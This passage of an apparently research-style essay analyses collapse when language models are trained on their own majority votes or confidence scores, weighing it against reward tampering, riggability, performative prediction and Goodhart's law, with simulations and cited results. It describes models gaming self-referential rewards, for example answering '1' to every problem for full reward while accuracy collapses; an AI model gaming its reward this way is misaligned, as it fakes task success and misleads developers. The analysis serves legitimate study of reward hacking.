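The update therefore favours any beginning after which the model is already certain what to write next. A phrase that the model has repeated several times is one such beginning, which fits the endless repetition in collapsed runs with these rewards. The example is simplified in that it gives each beginning its own separate probabilities. In a real network, an update that makes A more likely can also change what the model writes after A, so real runs can also become more certain at a given position as a side effect.

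We can force even the confidence rewards into the fixed form by counting the model's parameters as part of the state of the world. The reward is then a fixed function of that state, the actions are changes to the parameters, and the policy being judged is the training algorithm. Judging the training algorithm may be sensible, but it isn't what people mean when they say that a model hacked its reward.

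### Older names for a reward that the policy moves

Researchers had studied rewards that change with behaviour well before anyone trained language models on their own votes. Three concepts from that work might describe collapse.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) starts from the user's explicit or implicit assumptions under which the implemented reward should come to match the intended one. Typical assumptions are that the agent does not interfere with the program that computes the reward or with the feedback that trains that program. The agent tampers with its reward function if its influence makes any such assumption false. The paper explicitly excludes merely gaming a reward function. Skalse and colleagues, however, regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the line between tampering and gaming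 imprecise.

Majority vote fits this badly. The developer set up the vote so that the policy would determine its outcome, and the vote-counting program still works as written when a run collapses. One could argue that the developer tacitly assumed the votes would come from honest attempts at the problem, and that a boxed "0" beneath a correct derivation violates this assumption. But if violating any assumption counts as tampering, then every failure of a reward is tampering, and gaming is no longer excluded.

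The paper is more useful for its distinction between influencing a reward and having an incentive to influence it. In its main example, an agent in a grid of squares is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by walking over certain squares. An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. One proposed design instead chooses each action as if the current reward function will stay in place. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user or tamper with the function, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

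Updates that hold the vote constant have much the same structure. Each update improves the policy as judged by the current votes and gives no credit for making the next vote easier to win. Even the full slope contains no such credit when there are two answers and an odd number of samples, as calculated above. But every update under majority vote changes the policy that casts the next votes, whereas the reward function in the grid changes only if the agent goes to particular squares. Collapse can therefore happen even if the training creates no incentive to tamper.

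In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. They describe learning by the probability of each possible reward function given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is unriggable if the reward function it learns on average does not depend on the agent's policy. It is uninfluenceable, a stronger property, if the learning amounts to finding out facts about the environment.

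In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. If both parents would give the same answer, asking reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. The paper also compares an instruction to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago with an instruction to maximize the reward that someone will write in it an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward only under the second instruction.

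Majority vote is riggable by this definition. The possible reward functions are "reward 12" and "reward 15", and the most common answer among the samples determines which one applies, with no check on whether that answer is correct. With three samples, a policy that answers "12" with probability 0.6 gets the first function about 65% of the time. A policy that answers "12" with probability 0.1 gets it about 3% of the time.

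Armstrong and colleagues also trained small agents to show what can go wrong. In one case, both parents would say doctor, which gives a reward of 1, while banker gives 10. An agent that hasn't asked counts each career as half right. Asking would commit it to the lower reward, so it learns to choose banker without asking. It then earns 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward. That gap resembles a collapsed run. The important difference is that the agent gains by steering toward the banker reward, which is easier to earn, whereas a vote for "12" earns exactly as much as a vote for "15".

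Their analysis also explains why the same training can be described with either a fixed reward or a moving one. One can turn any learning process into a single combined reward, which scores each complete history with the reward function the agent would have learned from that history. For the three-sample vote, the average of this combined reward is $1 - p(1-p)$, the same fixed score as before. Armstrong and colleagues note that one can't tell from the combined reward whether the process was riggable. Calling majority vote a fixed rule is therefore correct, but it obscures that the policy's own answers determine which answer is rewarded.

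Riggability describes voting rewards well but doesn't cover confidence rewards, because its definition lets the reward function depend only on what the agent did and observed. A confidence reward depends on the agent's probabilities, which a record of its samples doesn't contain.

**Performative prediction.** The last candidate comes from the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. A model is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

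Stability and optimality both carry over to self-referential rewards if the reward function takes the place of the data. A policy is stable if no policy does better under the reward that it generates. Under majority vote, a policy that always gives the same answer to each problem is stable, even if the answer is wrong. It is also optimal, because it earns the maximum reward. With a token-entropy reward on a one-token answer, every policy is stable, because all answers score the same under the frozen reward, but only a fully certain policy is optimal. This matches the earlier finding that such training never changes the policy.

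Stability is therefore the better guide to where training with a frozen reward can stop, and it applies whether the reward is based on votes or confidence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large family of learning methods ends up at stable models. The proof requires only that a method's average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. It doesn't establish this for language models, but if something similar holds for them, we shouldn't expect changing the training algorithm alone to prevent convergence to a consistent policy.

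Performative prediction is the best of the three at describing how the reward moves, because it includes the rewards that riggability leaves out and doesn't assume a wish to interfere. But it can't define the failure. A traffic forecast that changes the traffic is judged by the resulting traffic, so making the forecast can make it true. Similarly, a model that answers "15" often enough makes 15 the majority answer, even though the correct answer is still 12. To call this a failure, we have to bring in accuracy separately, as Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues do.

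## Whether the model finds a shortcut that was not there at the start

Majority-vote training can bring a model to full reward in two ways. In lock-in, the model learns to always give the answer it gave most often to each problem before training, so if it mostly answered "15" to a problem, it now always does. In same-answer collapse, the model gives one answer, such as "0" or "1", to every problem, whatever it answered before.

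Lock-in is the sharpening that the theorem of He and colleagues describes. Same-answer collapse looks more like a shortcut, because the model earns full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. The theorem assumes that each problem's majority answer stays the same during training, so it can't explain this collapse unless the final answer was already the majority on every problem.

On a single problem, the average update always moves the model away from a minority answer. So if "1" starts as a rare answer and ends up as the only one, training on other problems must have pushed the model toward it, barring an unlikely run of votes.

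### The number of problems

Collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. used majority vote to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, was also stable.

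Because the number of steps was the same, runs on small sets repeated each problem far more often. Each problem came up 600 times in a run on 32 problems, about 38 times in a run on 512, and about once in a run on 16,384. Collapse therefore can't come from training too long on each problem. In the 32-problem run with wrong initial majorities, lock-in occurred without collapse, and accuracy on other problems still improved.

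He and colleagues suggest that small sets cause "localized overfitting", in which the model learns a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. They report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. This is weak support because they averaged the divergence over the training problems, and an average can't show whether the changes stayed local. It also doesn't explain why the threshold should lie between 128 and 512.

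Another of their experiments raises the possibility that accuracy can collapse even when the majority answers stay fixed. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, took the majority answers once, and then updated the model 1,024 times against these frozen labels. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. If they scored the reward against the frozen labels, the model had learned to give its initial majority answers and lost the ability to solve other problems. But training that long on old responses might ruin a model even with correct labels, so it is hard to draw conclusions about ordinary runs.

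### How a shared push grows

In a preprint from October 2026, Ding proposes that large training sets lead to collapse because the problems share parameters. The theory describes a simplified kind of training with $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of + on problem $i$, so that $z_i = 0$ means an even split. Ding writes

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that shared effect. In a language model, $v$ could be anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a bias toward a particular number or toward short answers.

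Majority-vote training changes both parameters. With small steps, the average change in $z_i$ is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $t$ counts updates and $\eta$ is the step size. The average majority-vote update on one problem with three samples is $F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of +, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems.

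The term with $F(z_i)$ is ordinary sharpening. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because a problem's own parameter changes only when that problem comes up in a batch. The term with $\langle F\rangle$ is a push shared by all problems. It doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, because every problem in every batch changes $v$. $\lambda$ is squared because it scales both the effect of each problem on $v$ and the effect of $v$ on each problem.

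Suppose that half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, all equally strongly. Their effects on $v$ cancel, $\langle F\rangle$ is zero, and each problem sharpens toward its own initial majority. If chance then moves every $z_i$ slightly toward +, the problems that leaned toward + lean further and their updates grow, while those that leaned toward − lean less and their updates shrink. The average $\langle F\rangle$ becomes positive and pushes all the problems further toward +.

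This feedback works only while neither answer is strongly favoured. $F$ rises with $z$ up to $z = \ln(2+\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.32$, where the favoured answer has a probability of 79%, and then falls, because a nearly certain answer leaves little room for change. Past that point, a slight shift toward + weakens the updates from problems where + is more likely and strengthens those from problems where − is more likely, so the shift dies out.

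The outcome depends on whether the shared push grows large enough before the problems become decided. Sharpening takes a number of updates proportional to $N$, while the push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$, so a larger training set gives the push more time. Let $a$ be the initial confidence, meaning the distance of every $z_i$ from zero at the start, and let $F^* \approx 0.0962$ be the largest value of $F$. The push then grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda^2 N G}$ in total, where $G = \ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, the critical number of problems is

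$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}.$$

Above this number, the push overturns the majority on every problem that leaned the other way, and all problems end with the same answer.

Suppose the model starts by giving its favoured answer to each problem 62% of the time, which corresponds to $a = 0.5$. Then $F(a) \approx 0.0576$ and $G \approx 0.514$. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ and replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with 2.64, the value that Ding fitted to simulations, gives a critical number of $2.64/(0.01 \times 0.514) \approx 514$. Simulations at these settings gave 536. The result is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found only by coincidence, because Ding did not measure $\lambda$ in a language model. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the formula would give 128.

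### Simulations and small networks

Ding's simulations include the random sampling, voting and batches that the equation averages away. The initial majority was correct on 80% of the problems. Above the critical number, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Below it, the reward also rose, but accuracy stayed near 80%. Close to the critical number, some runs collapsed to a single answer while others with identical settings did not, and chance determined which happened within roughly the first 100 passes through the data.

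Raising $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60. With Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, the threshold was about nine times higher at the same $\lambda$. When the favoured answer to every problem started at 80% or more, none of the favoured answers changed, even with ten times as much training.

Some results from language models fit this last prediction. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse on the easiest third of DAPO, which has about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that led to collapse in the smaller model. He et al. also found that nearly all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by step 200. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned model from the same family that starts with lower entropy, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout. Confidence isn't the only difference in these comparisons, so they don't isolate its effect.

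Ding also trained small Transformers, the same general kind of network as language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. Brief training with correct answers brought them to 82–92% accuracy, and Ding then trained them with majority vote alone. A plain Transformer has a strong shared direction, and it collapsed in 17 to 38 of every 42 runs, depending on how confident it was at the start. Another version runs the network on the problem and on a copy with the two groups swapped, then takes the difference between the outputs, which cancels any push common to all inputs. That version never collapsed in 168 runs, but when Ding added a strong shared bias to it, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

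The 168 stable runs are less surprising than they seem, because this version always gives opposite answers to a problem and its swapped copy, so it can't give the same answer to everything. The runs with the added bias are better evidence, because a single change to the network caused collapse.

The theory was much less useful for predicting which networks would collapse. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements from before majority-vote training, matched the usual outcome in 71% of the cases tested, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. For one plain network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the push, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Training also changes how strongly problems affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed, but in the plain networks this change was too small to explain the errors. Ding tested no pretrained language model, so the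 theory offers a mechanism for the dataset-size result but does not yet predict where the threshold lies.

### Forcing a balance between the answers

If a shared push causes collapse, blocking it should help. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, $\beta H(\bar p)$, to the objective for each batch. Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over the problems in the batch, $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, and

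$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

This entropy is highest when $q$ is one half. The bonus therefore favours an even mix of answers across problems but still lets the model become certain of its answer to each one. Ding calculates that a bonus weight above one half always weakens the push toward a single answer.

In the simulations, giving the bonus a weight of 0.5 or more prevented collapse with up to 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed at 78% for $a = 0.5$. In a plain Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more. But the Transformer's accuracy still fell to about chance. It gave the two answers about equally often and with high confidence, though they had little to do with the sums.

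Ding's explanation is that a network has other shared directions, which push some problems toward + and others toward −. The bonus doesn't oppose these because they leave the average unchanged. Once the bonus blocks the push toward a single answer, the strongest of these other directions grows instead. Same-answer collapse may be only the most visible case of a wider failure, in which many problems lose their initial answers together. A developer who checked only for repeated answers would have missed the failure in these runs.

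### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

In another preprint from October 2026, Wilson and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. They compare the update from majority votes with the update that true labels would have produced from the same responses. They measure the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

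Even two updates from true labels have a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 if they come from different problems, because most of each problem's contribution is specific to that problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into two halves and correct for this noise:

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

$X$ is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half of the problems and the true-label update on the other half. $Y$ is the cosine between the true-label updates on the two halves, and $Z$ is the cosine between the majority-vote updates on the two halves. The result estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and true-label updates would be with unlimited problems.

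For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, $c_\infty$ was between 0.997 and 1.013 at the start of training. Values above 1 come from sampling error. So, on average, majority votes pushed the starting models in the same direction as true labels would have.

The reason is that wrong votes on different problems push in nearly unrelated directions. For $B$ vectors $v_i$ of typical length $s$ and average alignment $\rho$, the length of their sum is given by

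$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

On problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, the alignment was 0.0066 for the true-label updates and 0.0002 for the errors that voting introduced. In a batch of 256 such problems, the summed true-label update is therefore about 1.6 times as long as it would be if the updates were unrelated, while the summed error is only about 3% longer than it would be if the errors were unrelated. The difference grows with batch size.

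To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, $c_\infty$ was 1.01, and the update kept its direction even at 30%. Random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ only shorten the expected update, to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its original length. They then flipped the same share of rewards by a single rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. This lowered $c_\infty$ to 0.29 at 20% and to −0.13 at about 30%, where the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

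These results may also help explain why self-certainty often fails sooner than majority vote. Self-certainty favours confident responses on every problem, so its errors share a direction. Its $c_\infty$ was 0.86 and 0.88 on the two Llama models, and correcting for response length lowered these to 0.79 and 0.76.

Updates on other problems can also correct a wrong majority answer. Of 134 hard problems outside the training set, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, while only three of the other 68 had lost theirs. The single-problem theorem doesn't allow for these changes either, so a changed majority isn't by itself a sign of a shortcut.

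### From errors that cancel to errors that add up

The two preprints' findings about the start of training are compatible. In Ding's balanced state, the problems' effects on the shared parameter cancel, much as the errors cancel in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. But Ding shows that such a balance can be unstable. A push that grows exponentially from a random shift is tiny at first, so an early measurement would hardly detect it.

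Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps of 256 problems each, less than a quarter of one pass through their set of 29,000. Even so, the errors from different steps had begun to point slightly in the same direction. Their average cosine between steps 3 and 11 was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label updates. This small shared component might be the start of a push toward a common answer, but it might also reflect something else, such as response length.

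Training with true labels also led to higher final accuracy. On MATH500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Updating the model in nearly the same direction at each step was evidently not enough to make the two runs end with the same accuracy.

The errors can no longer cancel once a common answer wins the vote on many problems, because the pseudo-labels for those problems are then wrong by the same rule, which gives full reward to any response that ends in "1". This resembles the experiment with flips by a common rule, although a rule about answers may behave differently from a rule about length. Repeating the gradient measurements throughout a run that collapses would test this account. If it is right, the errors should begin to share a direction before accuracy falls, and that direction should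 make the same answer more likely on most problems.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate, but the 32-problem runs of He and colleagues returned to each problem 600 times without collapsing. Both can be right if repetition causes lock-in, where repeating a wrong vote on one problem makes that answer permanent for that problem but doesn't necessarily spread it to others.

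### Whether amplified noise counts as hacking

Ding's theory involves no search for a shortcut, even though a policy that answers "1" to everything looks like one. The reward doesn't favour + over −, and chance determines which answer takes over. In language models, "0" and "1" probably start out more likely than other answers because they are common in mathematics. A slight initial imbalance of this kind would start the push towards one answer just as noise would.

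Noise starts the shift toward +, but the shift then grows because it raises the reward. In the earlier balanced state with $a = 0.5$, if every initial majority is correct, the average majority-vote reward, $1 - p(1-p)$, is 0.765 and accuracy is 62.2%. Moving every $z_i$ toward + by 0.5 lowers accuracy to 61.6% but raises the reward to 0.777, because the problems that already leaned toward + gain more reward than the others lose.

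Sharpening every problem toward its own majority by the same amount would give a higher reward (0.803) and a higher accuracy (73.1%). But this requires changing a separate parameter for each problem, while the shared shift changes only one. Suppose training has to make every answer at least 95% certain, which means moving every $z_i$ to 3 or −3. Sharpening changes each $u_i$ by 2.5, a total distance of $2.5\sqrt{N}$ in parameter space. Making every answer + requires a shift of 3.5, which means changing $v$ by 35 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

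With 32 problems, the distance is 14 for separate sharpening and 35 for the constant policy. With 512 problems, the first distance grows to 57 and the second stays at 35. Gradient descent doesn't simply go to the nearest solution, but the comparison shows how giving every problem the same answer can be a shortcut on a large training set but not on a small one.

The shortcut was therefore partly there at the start. The starting model already contains the shared parameter that makes the shortcut possible, but its most likely answer is not yet the same on every problem. Same-answer collapse is more than sharpening if training changes the model's most likely answer on most problems.

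A definition of reward hacking shouldn't depend on whether a search or amplified noise produced the shortcut. Reinforcement learning commonly finds exploits by trying actions at random and repeating those that score well. The racing boat presumably first circled by accident, and its behavior is still called reward hacking. The definitions in Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. don't depend on how a policy arose, because they compare only its average rewards with those of another policy.

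Knowing whether a run has locked in its initial answers or replaced them helps a developer choose a remedy. Smaller training sets may prevent collapse onto a single answer, but they don't correct a locked-in mistake. A developer can check without an answer key by recording the model's majority answer to each problem before training, then counting how many are unchanged afterward and how many problems now share an answer. The run has locked in if nearly all the majority answers are unchanged, and has collapsed if one answer has replaced most of them. The networks trained with Ding's bonus would probably show many changed answers with no common replacement, but so might a run that had corrected many of its mistakes. Only problems with known answers can show whether the changes were improvements.

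## Which kind of Goodhart effect it is

Before a model trains on its own votes, an answer that most of its responses share is more likely to be correct than one that few share. After long majority-vote training, nearly all its responses to a problem give the same answer, right or wrong, so agreement no longer indicates correctness. Goodhart's law predicts this kind of breakdown. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

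*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four kinds. In a regressional effect, selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors. In an extremal effect, selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In a causal effect, the person using the proxy breaks the relationship by acting on the system. In an adversarial effect, another agent with different goals breaks it.

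The type of Goodhart effect matters because each type has a different remedy. A more accurate proxy reduces regressional errors, and stopping training early limits extremal ones. Fixing a causal effect requires a proxy that training can't change.

### Selecting answers or changing the model

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever uses the proxy the regulator. The regulator can select, leaving the system as it is and keeping only the states in which the proxy exceeds some threshold. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. The regulator can also intervene, changing the system to raise the proxy, which makes causal effects possible.

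Developers both select answers by agreement and intervene to increase agreement. They select when they sample a frozen model many times and keep only the answers that at least 90% of the responses share, since the model would have given these answers anyway. They intervene when they train the model until 90% of its responses to every problem share an answer. If high-agreement answers are reliable when a developer selects them but unreliable when training has produced them, the Goodhart effect is causal.

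### Overconfident errors

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high score usually reflects both a good result and lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the four categories to fixed reward models, which predict the preferences of human raters. To avoid the cost of hiring raters, they let one large reward model supply "gold" scores that stood for the true goal, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. If the gold score and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, a response's expected gold score is a fixed fraction of its proxy score $s$:

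$$\text{expected gold score} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_n^2}\, s.$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the gold score and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a proxy score of 2 corresponds to an expected gold score of 1, and a proxy score of 4 to an expected gold score of 2. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls as the proxy score increases, so this kind of noise can't make it rise and then fall.

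*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so the errors of a majority vote are not independent of the goal. But dependence alone doesn't change the conclusion. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still keeps growing as the threshold on the proxy rises.

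Agreement in frozen models behaves like a noisy proxy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the rank correlation between a model's agreement and the correctness of its majority answer for twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never above 0.6, so a developer who accepts every high-agreement answer will accept many wrong ones. Using a stronger model barely changed the correlation on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement there, 0.89, but its correlation was only 0.20, about the same as the smaller "nano" model's.

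Regressional effects explain why pseudo-labels are imperfect from the start and why a frozen model's most confident responses include some overconfident mistakes. They don't explain why the pseudo-labels get worse, because selecting on a noisy proxy only picks out errors that already exist. In a majority-vote run described in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), pseudo-label accuracy kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply.

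The same researchers also used an answer key to mask the wrong pseudo-labels, and performance then stayed stable. This suggests that the wrong labels cause the collapse. But masking them probably also removes many of the hardest problems from training, so the experiment changes more than label quality.

Some critics of the taxonomy argue that a regressional effect isn't a Goodhart effect, because the proxy is no worse a measure than before. They have a point, since Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. If imperfect pseudo-labels were enough for a Goodhart effect, every majority-vote run would show one from its first step, including the runs that improve the model.

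### When agreement reaches its maximum

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of the extremal effect. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is based on a simplified relationship that is accurate enough within the observed range but wrong outside it. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

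Training pushes agreement outside its usual range, since in the theorem of He and colleagues the majority answer's share of the responses approaches 100%. As this happens, agreement also stops varying from one problem to the next.

Suppose a model faces 100 problems, and its agreement on each is the share of its responses that give the majority answer. Training then concentrates its responses to each problem on the initial majority answer.

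| Problems | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Correct majority answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 1 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1 | 15 |

Before training, majority answers with an agreement of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and those with an agreement of 0.4 are right 30% of the time. After training, all 100 answers have an agreement of 1, and 60 are right. If the minority answers are all wrong, a single response is correct 46.5% of the time before training (0.9 × 45 + 0.4 × 15 = 46.5 out of 100), so training raises accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. But a developer can no longer use agreement to work out which 60 answers to trust.

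This is a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because optimization has destroyed the relationship between proxy and goal. A Goodhart effect can therefore occur while accuracy improves. The change in accuracy depends on the minority answers. If they had all been correct wherever the majority was wrong, training would have lowered accuracy from 68% to 60%, and agreement would have become just as uninformative.

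The information becomes hard to detect before it disappears. In the sharpening theorem with $\beta = 1$, each completed round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.718. After six rounds, agreement is 0.9997 on the problems that began at 0.9 and 0.996 on those that began at 0.4. Someone who knew the exact probabilities could still separate the two groups, but a developer who draws eight responses per problem could not, because all eight would give the majority answer on 99.8% of the problems that began at 0.9 and on 97% of those that began at 0.4. The correlation between a unanimous vote and a correct majority falls from 0.32 before training to 0.07.

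The correlation between proxy and goal can vanish without harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal distributions, it approaches zero as the selection threshold rises because the selected scores differ so little. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign if the correlation vanishes while the goal approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The hundred-problem example is weak by the formal definition because accuracy stops at 60%. Same-answer collapse comes close to the strong version. These definitions describe selection above a rising threshold, so they apply to training only by analogy.

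For fixed reward models, Gao and colleagues blame extremal effects for most of the fall. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The gold score rises at first and falls once $\log d$ is large enough. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to responses that differ more and more from those on which the reward model was trained. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, which may be true only up to a point. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation because they should be more robust on unfamiliar text.

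A program that counts votes can't fail in this way, because it hasn't learned anything that could stop being true. It counts matching answers as accurately at the end of a run as at the start, but the answers come to match for a different reason.

The confidence rewards fit the extremal category better. When Huang and colleagues picked the most probable response from a frozen model's samples, selection alone lowered accuracy in some cases as the number of samples grew. Endless repetition under the average log-probability reward is probably another example. The starting model rarely writes such text but would already score it highly, so a developer who selected the highest-scoring response from an enormous sample would presumably get repetitive text even without training the model.

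### Setting agreement directly

In a starting model, agreement and correctness probably go together because both depend on how well the model can solve the problem. A model that can solve a problem tends to reach the same answer by different routes, while wrong answers are more likely to differ from each other. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which an intervention can break this kind of link.

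In the **shared cause** case, the regulator changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two tests while making one score a worse predictor of the other.

In the **intermediary** case, the regulator sets a variable between the goal and the proxy on the causal path. This can raise the proxy without affecting the goal.

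**Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the proxy itself, like a teacher who changes the grades.

Majority-vote training probably begins by improving the model's ability to solve problems, which is the shared cause of agreement and accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that early updates from majority votes point in nearly the same direction as updates from true labels. But a response earns the same reward however the agreement came about. When training raises agreement without improving that ability, it is manipulating the metric.

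The hundred-problem example shows the difference between selection and intervention. If a developer selects the frozen model's answers with an agreement of 0.9, 90% of them are correct. Training produces answers with even higher agreement, but only 60% of them are correct, because training raised agreement on the 50 problems where the model was weak without improving the answers.

If this were an extremal effect, very high agreement would be misleading in itself, so it should also mislead when training hasn't forced it on every problem. *RESTRAIN* (2025) provides some evidence that it doesn't. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the DAPO problems with a method that weights both the pseudo-labels and the problems. At step 510, after training had converged, the chance that the majority answer was correct still rose almost linearly with its number of votes. This is one checkpoint of one model,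 but it shows that agreement can remain informative even after a model has trained on its own labels.

Plain majority vote gave a different result in *From the Inside Out*, where Qwen2.5-7B trained on the AIME 2024 problems. The majority answer's share of the responses rose much faster than in a run with true labels and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off by about step 125. Learning to solve problems also makes a model more consistent, so the run with true labels roughly shows how much agreement to expect from real improvement. The faster rise suggests that much of the agreement had another source. The paper attributes this to using a voting method designed for fixed parameters on a model whose parameters change, which is essentially the causal diagnosis.

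Same-answer collapse provides stronger evidence, because selection can lower accuracy only to a certain point. A developer who draws more and more responses from a frozen model and takes the majority answer ends up with that model's most common answer to each problem. Accuracy then can't fall below the share of problems on which those answers are right. The small model that Ye and colleagues trained ended at 2.4% accuracy, almost certainly far below that share. No amount of selection by the starting model's votes would have made "1" the answer to nearly every problem.

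Confidence rewards can have a causal Goodhart effect as well as an extremal one. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems with such a reward, it usually became more confident in its answer without changing whether the answer was correct, which is almost pure metric manipulation.

Majority vote fits the definition less exactly. A teacher can change the grades without changing what the pupils know, but training can't raise agreement on a problem without changing how often the model gives each answer, which also affects its accuracy. The damage can also spread to other problems. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz uses the term "non-interference failure" for cases where someone's picture of the causes would have stayed accurate if no one had intervened, but the intervention had effects through channels the picture left out. The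 shared parameter in Ding's theory is such a channel, because an update that rewards agreement on one problem also changes the answers to all the others.

### Whether all reinforcement learning intervenes

Reinforcement learning always changes the model, so one could object that any reward used in training is open to metric manipulation. The causal label would then not distinguish self-referential rewards from other rewards.

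With a fixed reward, however, training behaves much like selection. It changes only how often the model writes each response, not the response's score or whether it is correct. A developer could get a similar result by drawing many responses from the original model and keeping the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. Gao and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, and its gold score peaked somewhat higher, but the two methods gave similar curves of gold score against proxy score.

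In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized policies for fixed proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized harder. They explain the fall geometrically, by treating each possible policy as a point in a flat-sided shape where every reward has a constant uphill direction. Optimization moves uphill on the proxy until it meets a side, and from there the best route for the proxy along that side can lead downhill on the true reward.

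The shape and the uphill directions stay the same during this process. A curve that rises and then falls doesn't prove a causal effect, because fixed rewards often produce such a curve too.

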